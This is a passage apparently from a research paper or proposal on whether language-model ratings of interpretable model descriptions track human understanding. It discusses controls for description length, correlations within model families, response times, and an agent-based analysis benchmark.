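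Long descriptions are probably hard for both people and language models, however, so the two sets of scores could correlate highly just because both fall as length increases. The analysis should therefore check whether the language-model score predicts human results better than a word count does, and whether it still predicts them among descriptions of similar length. It should also report the correlation within each family of models, because a language model might rank trees correctly against other trees and still overrate every equation.

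The results of Lage and colleagues suggest that response times need a separate comparison. If two descriptions get the same score from language models and from people, but people take three times as long over one of them, the score doesn't capture a difference that would matter to a busy clinician.

Each of the 30 model classes could also go through the BLADE test described above. Each class would then have a score from language models, a score from people and a measure of how well an agent analyses data with it. If the agent worked best with descriptions that people found hard to follow, designers would have to choose which reader to write for or print a separate description for each.
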